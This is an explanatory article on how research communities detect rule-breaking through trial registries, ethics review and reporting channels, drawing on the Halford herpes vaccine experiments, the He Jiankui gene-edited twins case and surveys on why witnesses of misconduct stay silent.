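# Registries and Reporting Channels for Detecting Rule-Breaking Researchers

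## How a research community learns of a violation

Scientists work under rules about honesty, safety, and the treatment of the people they experiment on, but hardly anyone routinely checks that they follow them. Day to day, only the people working in a laboratory see what happens there, so universities, funders, journals and governments mostly find out about a violation when somebody tells them or a document reveals it. Two tools are meant to make discovery more likely. A trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a study on human participants, ideally before the first participant enrols. A reporting channel is a defined route for telling someone with power to act about suspected wrongdoing. Both work alongside older checks by committees that approve research in advance, government inspectors, journal editors, and the press.

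Registries and reporting channels drew new attention after 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies and dozens of outsiders turned out to have known or suspected. Lawmakers have since begun to ask companies that build AI models for similar arrangements. How well these tools work depends a good deal on the kind of rule the researcher broke.

### Three kinds of rule-breaking

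American federal rules define research misconduct narrowly, as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees research misconduct for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), defines fabrication as making up data or results, falsification as manipulating materials or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research, and plagiarism as taking other people's ideas or words without credit. Honest error doesn't count. Under HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a finding also requires a significant departure from accepted practice, intent or at least recklessness, and proof that the misconduct more likely than not occurred. The regulation covers only research that has, or has sought, support from the Public Health Service, the group of agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH).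 It doesn't cover the ethical treatment of human subjects, which falls under other rules.

Working scientists use a looser definition of misconduct than the federal one. In *Observing and Reporting Suspected Misconduct in Biomedical Research*, Wells (2006) asked NIH-funded lead researchers about misconduct in their own departments. Although the questionnaire included the federal definition, reviewers excluded 64 of the 265 incidents described because they didn't fit it. Nine of the excluded incidents concerned ethics committees and human subjects.

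Experimenting on people without valid approval is a separate kind of violation, because the data can be honest. In 2013 William Halford, a microbiologist at Southern Illinois University, used hotel rooms a short drive from his laboratory to inject at least eight herpes patients with a live virus he had created. KFF Health News' *Years Before Heading Offshore, Herpes Researcher Experimented On People In U.S* reconstructs the episode from emails and interviews with one participant, and reports that Halford, who was not a physician, did not obtain written consent. In 2016 he ran a trial with 20 people on the Caribbean island of St. Kitts, also without an ethics committee. A forged approval letter does not count as valid approval either, since it protects participants no better than a missing one.

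Some research may be dangerous yet break no law. A team at the University of Alberta in Canada built horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of the smallpox virus, for a company called Tonix. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*, the company paid for the work and the lead scientist got the university's permission. Critics worried that similar methods could bring back smallpox. But American rules on dual-use research, meaning legitimate work that someone could turn into a weapon, did not apply. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, noted that the work was done abroad with private money, and that horsepox was not on the policies' list of agents anyway. A case study in the Pandora Report (2024) agrees that the biosecurity rules, read literally, did not cover the work, but says that biosafety review, which looks for the risk of accidental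 exposure, would probably have caught such a project in the United States.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now prohibits federal funding for work whose risks it judges too great to justify "in any circumstance". It mainly targets "dangerous" gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Privately funded work remains outside the ban while officials explore what to do about it, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are broad enough to hamper work on infectious disease. Whether an experiment counts as a violation can therefore depend on who paid for it, and specialists disagree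 about which experiments are dangerous.

The type of violation determines who is likely to detect it. Faked data leave traces, so the people likely to notice are those who handle the raw results and, later, editors and readers who examine the published results closely. An ethics committee can do little about faking because it approves the plan before the data exist. Anyone who asks for the approval letter can discover an unapproved experiment, even if its data are sound. Dangerous but lawful work may have sound data and every required approval, so the useful check is a funder or biosafety committee willing to exercise judgment before the work starts.

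A tip sent to the wrong office can also go no further. Under the HHS regulation, an institution that receives an allegation first assesses whether it appears to fit the definition of misconduct, involves Public Health Service support, and is credible and specific enough to follow up. A report of the hotel-room injections would not have met the definition. The regulation would still have left the university free to pursue the matter under its other rules, but someone would have had to pass the tip to the right office.

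### Approval in advance

An ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, must approve research on people before it begins. The US Food and Drug Administration's guide *What Patients Need to Know About Institutional Review Boards* describes a board of at least five members, including scientists, doctors and lay people. They weigh the risks, look at whom the researchers plan to recruit and how, check that payments don't pressure anyone into joining, and read the consent form to see whether participants will understand it. The board can approve the study, demand changes or refuse, and it reviews the work again at intervals.

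Most of this work is reading. The committee sees the protocol that the researcher chose to submit, so it cannot detect a researcher who never applies.

Inspectors rarely check the review boards themselves. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, counted about 2,300 boards in the country. The FDA conducted an average of 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and at that rate inspecting every board once would take about 17 years. The Office for Human Research Protections, which also oversees the boards, aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. Neither agency had measured how well the boards protect research participants, partly because no validated measure exists. The FDA later calculated that inspecting each board once every five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times its current number. It adopted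 the five-year schedule only for independent boards, which belong to no university or hospital and review about half of the research the FDA regulates.

The FDA also inspects trial sites, partly to verify data that sponsors submit. These inspections are a much stronger check on a company seeking approval for a drug than on a researcher who has filed nothing with the agency.

These reporting systems are poorly suited to heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that the change can pass to later generations. Somatic editing changes the body cells of an existing patient, and the change is not inherited. The National Academies and the Royal Society's *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) explains that somatic editing falls under the established oversight of gene therapy, with ethics review, a national regulator's permission and central reporting of side effects.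 Heritable editing would happen in fertility clinics, where the rules vary widely between countries. In a 2018 survey covering 89 countries, 64 percent of those that responded had legislation on assisted reproduction. The United States generally requires no regulatory approval for assisted reproduction, although as of 2020 budget provisions barred the FDA from considering an application for heritable editing. Such a ban makes heritable editing unlawful but does not provide for inspections of clinics.

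### From plan to publication

A study passes through many hands before anyone reads about it, and different people get a view at each point.

| Stage | Who can see a violation | How it could surface |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The researcher, close colleagues, outside advisers | The researcher declares the study in a registry; an adviser reports it |
| Approval | Ethics and biosafety committees | The committee refuses or asks questions; an inspector reads its files |
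| Funding | Grant reviewers, investors, the university | A funder asks for proof of approval |
| Recruitment | Prospective participants, recruiters, patient groups | Someone looks for the registry entry, complains, or calls a reporter |
| Experiment | Laboratory and clinic staff, participants | An insider reports it; an inspector visits |
| Manuscript | Co-authors, editors, peer reviewers | A journal asks for the approval and registration details |
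| Publication | Any reader | Critics, other laboratories or the press find the problem |

Halford's work shows that many people can see part of a violation without anything coming of it. KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules* reports that he went ahead with the St. Kitts trial after failing to secure federal funding or an ethics committee's backing. Recruitment ran partly through Facebook. A woman who had received the vaccine herself helped find patients and organise the sessions for the 2013 injections. Halford wrote to participants from his university email account and mentioned that a graduate student might run some of the results. When he later tried to publish, peer reviewers objected to the lack of safety measures and the paper was not accepted.

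That kept the paper out of a journal but did not prompt a university inquiry. The university says it learned of the St. Kitts trial in October 2016, after the trial had ended. It opened an inquiry the following August, more than a month after reporters started asking about Halford's methods. Halford had died in June. The press finally exposed the violations about four years after the first known injections, and by then a participant from 2013 feared that the vaccine had given him a second type of herpes.

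People who are well placed to see a violation may not want it stopped. Some of those who knew what Halford was doing supported him. Participants hoped for a cure, and one of the company's investors called the offshore trial a "test case" against the FDA.

The government's capacity had also shrunk. The Office for Human Research Protections issued more than 100 public letters on alleged abuses in 2002, but only one in 2017 by the time KFF Health News published *Unregulated Herpes Experiments Expose ‘Black Hole’ Of Accountability*. Its compliance staff had fallen from six in 2008 to two. The agency said it now resolved many concerns directly with institutions and complainants. That may be true, but outsiders have little evidence by which to judge such work. The agency could claim authority over Halford's privately funded trial only because his university had volunteered to follow federal protections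 in all its research, a pledge that more universities were dropping.

The evidence on how colleagues learn of a violation is better for research misconduct proper. Among the 164 scientists in the Wells survey whose accounts fitted the federal definition, only 10 percent had seen the main incident happen. 27 percent worked it out from its products, such as suspicious data, and 31 percent first heard about it from someone else and then saw evidence themselves. Nearly all the respondents were senior, so the figures probably understate how often people at the bench see misconduct directly, but a good deal of detection still seems to start with word of mouth.

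### Detection, deterrence and error

Detection here means that someone with the power to act on a violation learns of it. Gossip within a laboratory does not count. Similarly, under the HHS regulation, a disclosure becomes an "allegation" only when it comes directly to the attention of an official at the institution or at HHS. Detection before the research begins can prevent harm, as when an ethics committee refuses a plan, whereas a journal editor who notices the missing approval can only respond afterward.

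Deterrence, in which a researcher keeps to the rule for fear of getting caught, is much harder to count. A registry that never exposes anybody might be deterring every offender or missing every one, and no one can tell which from its records alone. Fear of exposure can also lead people to hide violations rather than comply. Halford, for example, wrote to one participant that it would be "suicide" to become too public about his methods, but he continued using them.

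A false negative is a violation that a tool fails to flag, and a false alarm is a flag on work that broke no rule. The available numbers for misconduct are rough. Between 1994 and 2003 the Office of Research Integrity made about 13 findings a year, while Wells projected, on a conservative reading of the survey, some 2,325 suspected incidents a year among NIH-supported scientists. A suspected incident is not necessarily misconduct, and only about 6 percent of the allegations that reached the office held up. Still, 6 percent of 2,325 would be around 140 cases a year, about ten times the number found. The other 94 percent of allegations were not all false alarms, since an allegation can be true but impossible to prove.

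Efforts to reduce missed violations tend to increase false accusations, and vice versa. A channel that takes anonymous tips from anywhere will receive more reports of real violations, but also more reports motivated by grudges. The National Academies and the Royal Society wanted complainants to stay anonymous. To guard against false accusations, they also wanted the details of a complaint kept from the public until someone had investigated it.

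Those who recommended an international channel for concerns about heritable editing knew of no exact precedent for one open to anybody. The nearest model they offered was the World Anti-Doping Agency's system for reports about athletes. Such a channel depends on someone other than the researcher deciding to report. That person has to know about the work, recognise it as a violation, find the right office and accept the personal risk. A registry relies instead on the researcher to disclose the work, and a researcher has good reason to leave out a forbidden study. The missing entry can still be a clue, but only if a colleague has heard of the trial, thinks to look it up, and has somewhere to report that it isn't registered.

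## Who knew about the gene-edited babies, and what they did

He Jiankui (He is the family name) was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, China. In the autumn of 2018, a woman in his trial gave birth to twin girls whose DNA his team had altered when they were embryos. The team had used CRISPR, a cheap and easy tool for editing DNA, to damage CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to infect immune cells. The fathers in the trial had HIV, and He wanted to make their children resistant to it. Clinics could already keep a father's HIV from reaching a child by washing the sperm before in vitro fertilisation (IVF). He's team also did this, so the children stood to gain little from the editing.

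The claim that some sixty people knew about the experiment comes from one man, Ryan Ferrell, the American publicist whom He Jiankui hired. Cohen, in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*, reports that Ferrell listed "five dozen" people outside the study who knew or suspected. The list mixes knowledge with suspicion, and a longer list makes Ferrell's former client look less like someone who acted alone. Cohen names about a dozen of them. One, Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-invented CRISPR editing, learned of the experiment only after the twins were born, so probably fewer than sixty people could have prevented it.

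### The plan and the first consent meeting

He Jiankui earned his doctorate under Michael Deem, a bioengineer at Rice University in Houston, and then worked at Stanford under Stephen Quake, a specialist in DNA sequencing. After returning to China, he founded Direct Genomics, which licensed Quake's technology. Many of the people who heard about the embryo work had met He through the company, although the work was not a company project.

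In January 2017 He spoke at a small meeting on the ethics of gene editing, which Doudna had organised in Berkeley with William Hurlbut, a physician and bioethicist at Stanford. He concluded there that making gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later, on 7 March, he applied to the ethics committee of the HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital in Shenzhen for approval to make gene-edited people. The form carries seven signatures, and the committee's chair had once been a director of Direct Genomics. The hospital later denied that its committee had met to consider the application and said it suspected forgery; if so, the committee never had the chance to refuse. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that investigators in Guangdong province also accused He of forging ethics papers.

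Recruitment began that month through an AIDS group in Beijing. On 5 June 2017, He visited Hurlbut at Stanford and said nothing about a study in progress. Five days later, two couples came to his university to discuss taking part. One of the consent forms described a technique that might "produce an IVF baby naturally immunized against AIDS", so anyone who read it could tell what the study was for. A member of the laboratory filmed part of the 50-minute meeting, and the video shows two outsiders present, Deem and Yu Jun, a co-founder of the sequencing company now known as BGI.

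Yu confirms that he was there but says he did not know that He Jiankui planned to implant edited embryos. Yu told Cohen that he and Deem were chatting about something else, and said, "What was happening in the room was not my business".

Deem's role is in dispute. Associated Press' *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) reports that he encouraged He, played a large part in the project and was present when some participants gave consent. His lawyers later stated that he did not meet the twins' parents or anyone else whose embryos the team edited. Deem could still have attended a meeting with couples whose embryos were never edited, but this is unlikely because both couples at the June meeting volunteered, and He later said that only one of the eight couples in the trial dropped out. Williams' *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* relays reports by the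 health news site STAT that a paper on the trial submitted to the journal *Nature* listed Deem as its final author and, according to a single unnamed source, that Deem regularly received data on the participants during the trial. Deem denies this through his lawyers.

### People who heard of an intention

People who objected to He Jiankui's plans tended to hear less about them afterwards. Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at MIT, learned of the idea before any pregnancy and told He it was nuts. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019), He kept detailed records of who supported his plans and told Jaenisch nothing more.

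He Jiankui also visited Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician who works on gene editing, in early 2018. Cohen dates the visit to January and the Associated Press to February. He Jiankui told Porteus that a hospital ethics board had approved the project. Porteus was angry and spent at least half an hour explaining that the experiment met no medical need and that He Jiankui hadn't discussed it publicly. He also urged him to talk to senior colleagues in China. Porteus heard nothing more and assumed that he had talked He Jiankui out of it. "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry," Porteus said after the births. By the time of the visit, the team had already transferred one edited embryo, without success.

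William Hurlbut spent many hours with He and says that he consistently opposed the project, but his statements differ on how much he suspected. In Cloer's interview, *Genetically Modified Babies*, Hurlbut says he knew that implanting edited embryos was He's long-term goal, but not that He was close to doing it. The Stanford Daily quotes him as having had "no clue" that He had already implanted any. In December 2018, he told the Associated Press that when He visited four or five weeks earlier, he suspected an attempt had taken place. At the time of that visit, the twins had either been born or were about to be. The last two statements are hard to reconcile, even though suspecting is not knowing and people tend to remember their suspicions as clearer after a scandal.

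Steve Lombardi, a consultant who had once run the sequencing company behind Quake's technology, took a friendlier view. In August 2017, He Jiankui asked him to find investors for a new "genetic medical tourism" company, to be based in China or Thailand. Lombardi thought the technology was still too crude to edit embryos safely, and he told He Jiankui to deal with the ethics. Lombardi sounded out several investors and was arranging meetings when He Jiankui backed out in January 2018.

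The role of Mark DeWitt, a biophysicist at Berkeley, is less clear. He Jiankui's draft paper on the twins thanked DeWitt for editing the manuscript. DeWitt says that he tried to dissuade He, and that he saw the paper but gave only "pretty general" feedback and did not edit it.

Rumours eventually reached the organisers of an international summit on genome editing, due to open in Hong Kong on 27 November 2018. The British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, one of the organisers, writes in *CRISPR babies* (2019) that about a month beforehand several of them heard that He was editing embryos in the hope of making HIV-resistant children, and that he had local ethics approval. They invited him to speak, thinking that he might benefit from a meeting about safety, ethics and regulation. He accepted almost at once. The summary of his talk that he sent in advance did not mention that he had implanted edited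 embryos.

### People who knew of a pregnancy

In April 2018, He Jiankui told Quake and several others connected with Direct Genomics that a woman was pregnant with edited embryos. From then on, some people outside the study knew, rather than guessed, that he had gone ahead.

Quake had known of the ambition for years. Quake says he discouraged it and, when He Jiankui pressed on, told him to go through the proper ethical and regulatory channels. But when Quake heard of the pregnancy, he replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement! Hopefully she will carry to term". The president of He Jiankui's university later accused Quake of giving instructions on the experiment and its publicity. Stanford reviewed the conduct of Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut and cleared all three. *Stanford statement on fact-finding review related to Dr. Jiankui He* (2019) says they had no part in the research, expressed serious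 concerns, and, when He Jiankui ignored them, urged him to obtain consent and ethics approval and to publish in a peer-reviewed journal.

The advice to follow procedure was weak because He Jiankui could satisfy it with a document. He told the Stanford researchers that he had the approvals, and people without access to the hospital's files could not easily tell whether those approvals were genuine.

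Craig Mello of the University of Massachusetts, a Nobel laureate and unpaid adviser to Direct Genomics, objected in writing. In emails that Choi and Marchione obtained for *US Nobelist was told of gene-edited babies, emails show* (2019), Mello told He Jiankui he was glad for him but wrote, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this," and warned, "You are risking the health of the child you are editing." Mello still remained an adviser for eight more months, attended a company meeting in China about a week before the summit, and resigned on 6 December, after the news was out.

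Mello says that he had no idea He was personally interested in human gene editing, and that their earlier talks were "hypothetical and broad". This is hard to reconcile with an email Mello sent after the two spoke in November 2017, which introduced He to a colleague, the infectious disease specialist Katherine Luzuriaga, for advice on HIV transmission "for a therapy he is contemplating". Luzuriaga had a short phone call with He. According to the university, she did not know that her advice might be used for an embryo-editing project, so she may have helped him unknowingly.

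Bill Efcavitch, another adviser to the company, had doubted that the pregnancies would be viable and asked He why he would risk his career. After the April email, he privately hoped this pregnancy would fail. Ferrell had misgivings too, but he left his public relations firm to work for He full time, reasoning that the birth would be an enormous story whatever he did.

The evidence is weaker in two other cases. According to two unnamed sources cited by Cohen, Pei Duanqing, a Chinese stem-cell scientist on the summit's organising committee, learned of the implanted embryos a few months before the meeting and strongly criticised the work. Pei declined to discuss it. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, began talking with He in August 2018 about opening a clinic in China. Zhang first said that he barely knew He, then acknowledged the discussions but denied any involvement with the babies.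 How much Zhang knew about them is uncertain.

| Response | Heard of the plan | Heard of a pregnancy before the births |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement or practical help | Deem (what he learned later is disputed); Lombardi | Quake, in his reply to the April email; Ferrell |
| Private objection | Jaenisch, Porteus, William Hurlbut | Mello; Efcavitch, who questioned the risk to He's career; reportedly Pei |
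| Advice to seek approval or attend to the ethics | Lombardi | Quake |
| Withdrawal | Porteus, who assumed that He had given up | Mello, who asked to hear no more |

Several people responded in more than one way, and some objected forcefully, but they raised all their objections with He himself. In *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (Issues in Science and Technology), the Stanford law professor Henry Greely lists seven academics who had hints or direct knowledge of the work, and concludes that none of them disclosed it to anyone in advance. Greely adds that all seven say they discouraged He, which does not fit Deem, who defended the work. Their reasons for keeping quiet ranged from scientific confidentiality to not knowing whom to call.

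The people with the firmest information also received it late. A report in 2017 might have stopped the embryo transfer that led to the twins, but most people who had heard anything by then knew only that the researcher hoped to create gene-edited babies. By April 2018 the evidence was much stronger, but the twins' mother was already pregnant. A report then could still have mattered, because a second woman in the trial became pregnant with an edited embryo later that year.

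### How the secret came out

He planned to reveal the births himself. Ferrell had helped him prepare a scientific paper, a set of videos and an exclusive for a news agency reporter, all for release a month or two after the summit. Nature, where he hoped to publish, required authors to register human trials in a public database before submitting a manuscript. On 8 November 2018, which by most accounts was after the twins were born, He added the study to China's official clinical trial registry. Ferrell didn't know about the entry.

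Antonio Regalado, a reporter for MIT Technology Review, had heard rumours while visiting China and went looking for documents. The trial documents he found described editing human embryos and then transferring them into women's uteruses, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018). Data attached to the listing showed genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks and suggested that one fetus was a mosaic, meaning that its cells carried different edits. An ethics statement included a prediction that the innovation would surpass IVF. The documents named HarMoniCare as the hospital that had approved and conducted the trial, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists condemn ‘crazy’ and ‘unethical’ gene-editing experiment*. They did not show whether anyone had given birth, and He Jiankui refused to tell Regalado.

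The entry's dates showed that it was retrospective. Sixth Tone's *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* reports that it listed a study period of 7 March 2017 to 7 March 2019, which began twenty months before the registration. The registry's rules required researchers to register before recruiting their first participant. A second entry by He, for a trial that would edit a different gene in human embryos, was also listed as "retrospective", according to BioCentury's *Trial registry shows He targeting PCSK9 in human embryos*.

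The registry's staff did notice problems, but they handled evidence of an extraordinary experiment as a deficient application. On 8 November, more than two weeks before the story broke, they told He and a co-applicant that the trial did not meet the requirements for registration. By 28 November the two had still not answered questions about ethics review, consent, design and funding. Sixth Tone calls this a rejection, but the entry remained public, and from 30 November its status was "suspended or paused".

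Doudna learned of the births on 22 November, when He sent her an email with the subject line "Babies Born". According to Greely's chronology, *Henry T Greely on He Jiankui's CRISPR babies* (2021), she telephoned Anne-Marie Mazza, who was running the summit for the US National Academies, and then David Baltimore, the chair of the organising committee. She also brought her flight to Hong Kong forward by a day. The group spent the next few days discussing how to handle the news and tell the other organisers. Of the people who heard directly from He, Doudna is the only one whose account shows that she passed the information on at once. She had an obvious place to take it because the summit was about to open, but the organisers had no authority over He, and the twins had already been born.

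Regalado's article appeared at about 8:15 a.m. on 26 November, Hong Kong time. Within three hours, the news agency published its long-prepared story confirming the twins' birth, and He released his videos. Two days later he told the summit about the second pregnancy.

The registry entry exposed the experiment, but only because a journal's rule had led He to create it and a reporter who had already heard rumours went looking. It brought the disclosure forward by perhaps a month or two, which may still have changed the outcome for He. William Hurlbut told Cloer that if the results had come out as planned, with a journal's approval, He would have been in less trouble, and in China perhaps in none.

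### A lone rogue or a shared failure

Official Chinese investigators in Guangdong blamed He, saying that he had deliberately evaded supervision and that his team had sent other people to take blood tests in place of the men with HIV, whom Chinese rules barred from assisted reproduction. Cohen objected that the authorities had released no proof and let no outsiders take part. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He and two collaborators of practising medicine illegally. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Scandal and the Summit*, Alta Charo, an American bioethicist and summit organiser, also attributed the failure to He, not the scientific community.

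George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was not in the circle, told Cohen that He "had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'." Church also inferred that the Chinese government knew what was happening at every step, because its surveillance is so good and He was not especially secretive. Chinese national bodies said they had not known. The most concrete evidence that officials knew is a text message in which He mentions discussing the date of the announcement with a "Mayor Xie". Two people close to He identify this man as a deputy mayor responsible for science in a district of Shenzhen. Xie did not reply to Cohen's questions. Even if the two are right, a local official's knowledge would not show that the national government knew.

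Church and the investigators may both be partly right, because He Jiankui did not tell all his confidants the same thing. Porteus and William Hurlbut thought they were arguing about a future experiment, while Quake, Mello and Efcavitch were accurately told of a pregnancy. Deception can explain why Porteus and Hurlbut did not raise the alarm, but not why the other three stayed silent.

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that members of the circle were complicit to a degree because they stayed silent. They adopt an account of complicity in which failing to act contributes to a wrong if acting would have prevented it, or if the person had a duty to act. They think the first condition was almost certainly met, since the experiment closed as soon as the public heard of it. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a private warning about someone's intentions exerts much less pressure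 than worldwide headlines about living babies. The argument from duty is stronger, because professional codes already call for scientists to report suspected wrongdoing, even at some disadvantage to themselves. Chen and colleagues accept that most of the circle were marginal to the study and probably did not share its aims.

Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine at Arizona State University, is William Hurlbut's son and one of the seven academics on Greely's list. He criticizes scientific leaders more than the individuals He Jiankui confided in. His main criticism is of a report on genome editing that the US National Academies published in February 2017. The report said that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it described as "necessarily vague". In Benjamin Hurlbut's view, a small elite had assumed the right to decide how society should govern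 the technology, and had failed to draw a clear enough line. He thinks those leaders then avoided examining their own part by treating the case as one rogue among responsible scientists. The Hastings Center quotes him as saying that He Jiankui was "acting in line with" a scientific culture that prizes celebrity and firsts.

He cited the report in his March 2017 ethics statement, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019) point out in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the ‘CRISPR babies’ experiment?* that he attended and spoke at several meetings where scientists discussed whether heritable editing was acceptable. When Charo asked him over dinner in Hong Kong whether he understood the principles in the guidance, he answered, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria".

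Members of the committee that wrote the report reject the charge. Richard Hynes of MIT, who co-chaired it, says that reading the report as permission for He's work strains the facts, because He ignored its criteria. He adds that the committee had asked for government regulation as well as self-regulation. Charo doubts that He would have stopped even if the committee had recommended a moratorium. The dates partly support her. According to the Guangdong investigators, He began assembling his team in June 2016, eight months before the report came out. On that timeline, the idea did not come from the report, though He may have used its language in his application.

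## Why people who know say nothing

After the gene-edited babies were born, the scientists who had talked with He Jiankui gave similar reasons for having told nobody. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that they weren't sure what he intended or believed that someone had dissuaded him, and that they felt bound to keep his confidence. The most consistent reason was that no global body oversaw such work. Fear of reprisal, which keeps many junior researchers quiet, is not among these reasons, perhaps because He had little power over the careers of established scientists abroad.

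### Reasons other than fear

A witness may say nothing because they doubt that the researcher will go through with a plan, or that any rule forbids it. Horbach, Breit and colleagues (2020), in *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct*, collected written accounts from staff at eight European universities who had come across misconduct. One doctoral student knew of someone who kept running analyses until a result came out significant, and did not report it because it was "not actually forbidden". Clear violations were reported more often, with reports made in 38 of the 60 cases of plagiarism and 11 of the 13 cases of fabrication, compared with 16 of the 49 cases involving authorship. (The paper's conclusion lists fabrication among the forms that people tend not to report, which contradicts its own counts.) A foreign scientist who heard about a plan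 in Shenzhen probably didn't know whether Chinese law prohibited it.

Confidentiality is a weaker excuse. Scientists keep quiet about each other's unpublished work mainly so that rivals can't take the ideas, which is little reason to conceal a danger to a child. Still, each of He Jiankui's confidants had to decide alone whether this case was an exception.

Loyalty is harder to document as a reason for silence. Former supervisors such as Deem and Quake may well have hesitated to ruin someone whose career they had helped to build, but that is a guess. Among the Europeans, one researcher kept quiet partly because the study mattered to a doctoral student who was running out of time to finish a dissertation. Another said a professor had decided not to report the matter, in order to protect the faculty's reputation.

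Some people object in private and believe that this has worked, as Porteus did. *How should researchers cope with the ethical demands of discovering research misconduct?* (Vie, 2020) sorted 148 cases from the same European survey by what the respondent did and how it turned out. Reporting succeeded for 25 of the 79 people who tried it, while other responses, usually confronting the person directly, succeeded for only five of 45. The comparison is somewhat unfair to private objections, because Vie counted a success only if the wrongdoer faced consequences and someone repaired any damage, and private objections seldom bring consequences. In one of the private successes, a journal editor got some authors to rewrite paragraphs they had recycled from their own earlier work, and noted the incident in the journal's database in case they did it again. Unlike the editor, Porteus had no way to refuse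 He anything or to check later whether he had stopped.

Other witnesses want to report but can't find anyone to tell. One of the Europeans wrote, "No idea where I can report this." American universities appoint a research integrity officer to receive allegations, but these officers can be hard to find. *Survey study of research integrity officers' perceptions of research practices* reports that an online search for the officer at 62 leading North American universities in June 2020 found nothing for nine of them. Pages that did mention the role did not clearly explain how to find the officer or lodge an allegation.

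The problem is worse across borders, since an integrity officer in California has no authority over a hospital in Shenzhen. Kofler replies that anyone with enough knowledge and concern could have gone to a dean, the NIH or a scientific society, or written a blog post. This is partly right, since a dean might have passed the warning on, and publicity did stop the trial when it finally came. But choosing between a dean who may be powerless and going public is a lot to ask of a person with a suspicion.

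### How often researchers report

The survey that Wells ran at the polling company Gallup for the Office of Research Integrity also gives a rough idea of how often American scientists report. It sampled 4,298 lead researchers, one per department so that two people would not describe the same incident, and received 2,212 usable answers. Respondents said that someone had reported 58 percent of the 201 suspected incidents to the institution. They had reported 24 percent themselves, and as far as they knew, nobody had reported 37 percent.

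Reporting was more common where the respondent knew the procedure. Those who had read their institution's policy said that 71 percent of the incidents had reached officials, against 42 percent among those who hadn't. The figure was 70 percent among those who knew whom to tell and 32 percent among those who didn't. Most of the gap comes from reports that somebody else made, so it is weak evidence that telling people where to report gets them to do it. Of those who knew whom to tell, 28 percent had reported the incident themselves, compared with 23 percent of those who didn't know, a group of only 22 people. Researchers who know the policy may hear more about what their colleagues report, and some may have looked it up because of the incident.

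Wells also asked what would make reporting more likely. The most common suggestion was protection or anonymity for the person reporting, which made up about a fifth of all suggestions. Roughly 7 percent were for a reporting system or a person to report to.

Rank made no significant difference in the American survey, but 94 percent of the sample were senior, so the survey could hardly have detected one. Horbach and colleagues surveyed a wider range of people in 2017, contacting the academic staff of the eight universities, about 20,800 people. Of these, 1,126 took part and 194 answered open questions about a case they knew of.

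Professors said they had reported the case 67 percent of the time, compared with 35 to 39 percent for associate professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students. Staff with permanent contracts said they had reported it 59 percent of the time, and those with temporary contracts 31 percent. The gap by contract may largely reflect the gap by rank, since professors usually have permanent posts and doctoral students almost never do. Men and women gave similar answers.

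Junior researchers more often discussed the matter with colleagues (35 percent of postdoctoral researchers did, compared with 7 percent of professors). Word of misconduct may spread through a department this way without reaching anyone who can act on it. A case reported to a superior can also go no further. One doctoral student took a case to her professor, who insisted on keeping it from the ethics officer because the group wanted to fix the problem itself.

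The 194 answers can't support precise rates. Only about 5 percent of the staff took part in the survey, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Professors made up 32 percent of those who described a case but only 12 percent of the staff. About two dozen respondents were postdoctoral researchers. The invitations went to current staff, so the survey largely missed people who had left after a dispute. Horbach and colleagues ran no significance tests and offer their findings as hypotheses for others to test.

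In more recent surveys, researchers were much more likely to agree that misconduct should be reported than to say they would report it themselves. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University* (2025) found that 93 percent of 244 respondents at an Ethiopian university agreed that investigators should report misconduct. *NSF Fellows' perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity* (2023) asked American researchers who had held a National Science Foundation fellowship what they would do themselves. Fewer than one in three said they would report it, and more than half weren't sure they would do anything.

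All these surveys cover misconduct in general, and the two that give reporting rates mostly cover incidents at the witness's own institution. Most of the people He confided in were outsiders, often in another country, and many knew only of a plan, so they were probably less likely to report than the witnesses in the surveys.

### Whether there is a duty to report

The US National Academies told young researchers in *On Being a Scientist* (1995) that anyone who has witnessed misconduct has "an unmistakable obligation to act". The 2009 edition kept the phrase, and Vie takes "act" to mean reporting to the relevant authorities. European guidelines, at least as of 2018, tended to treat reporting as voluntary.

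That comparison comes from *Is failure to raise concerns about misconduct a breach of integrity?* (Satalkar and Shaw, 2018). Satalkar and Shaw would like codes of conduct to include a duty to raise concerns. They interviewed 33 researchers in medicine and the life sciences at five Swiss universities, and a large majority thought that failing to speak up compromises a researcher's integrity. Vie objects that Satalkar and Shaw never define "raising a concern", which makes it hard to know how much their duty would require.

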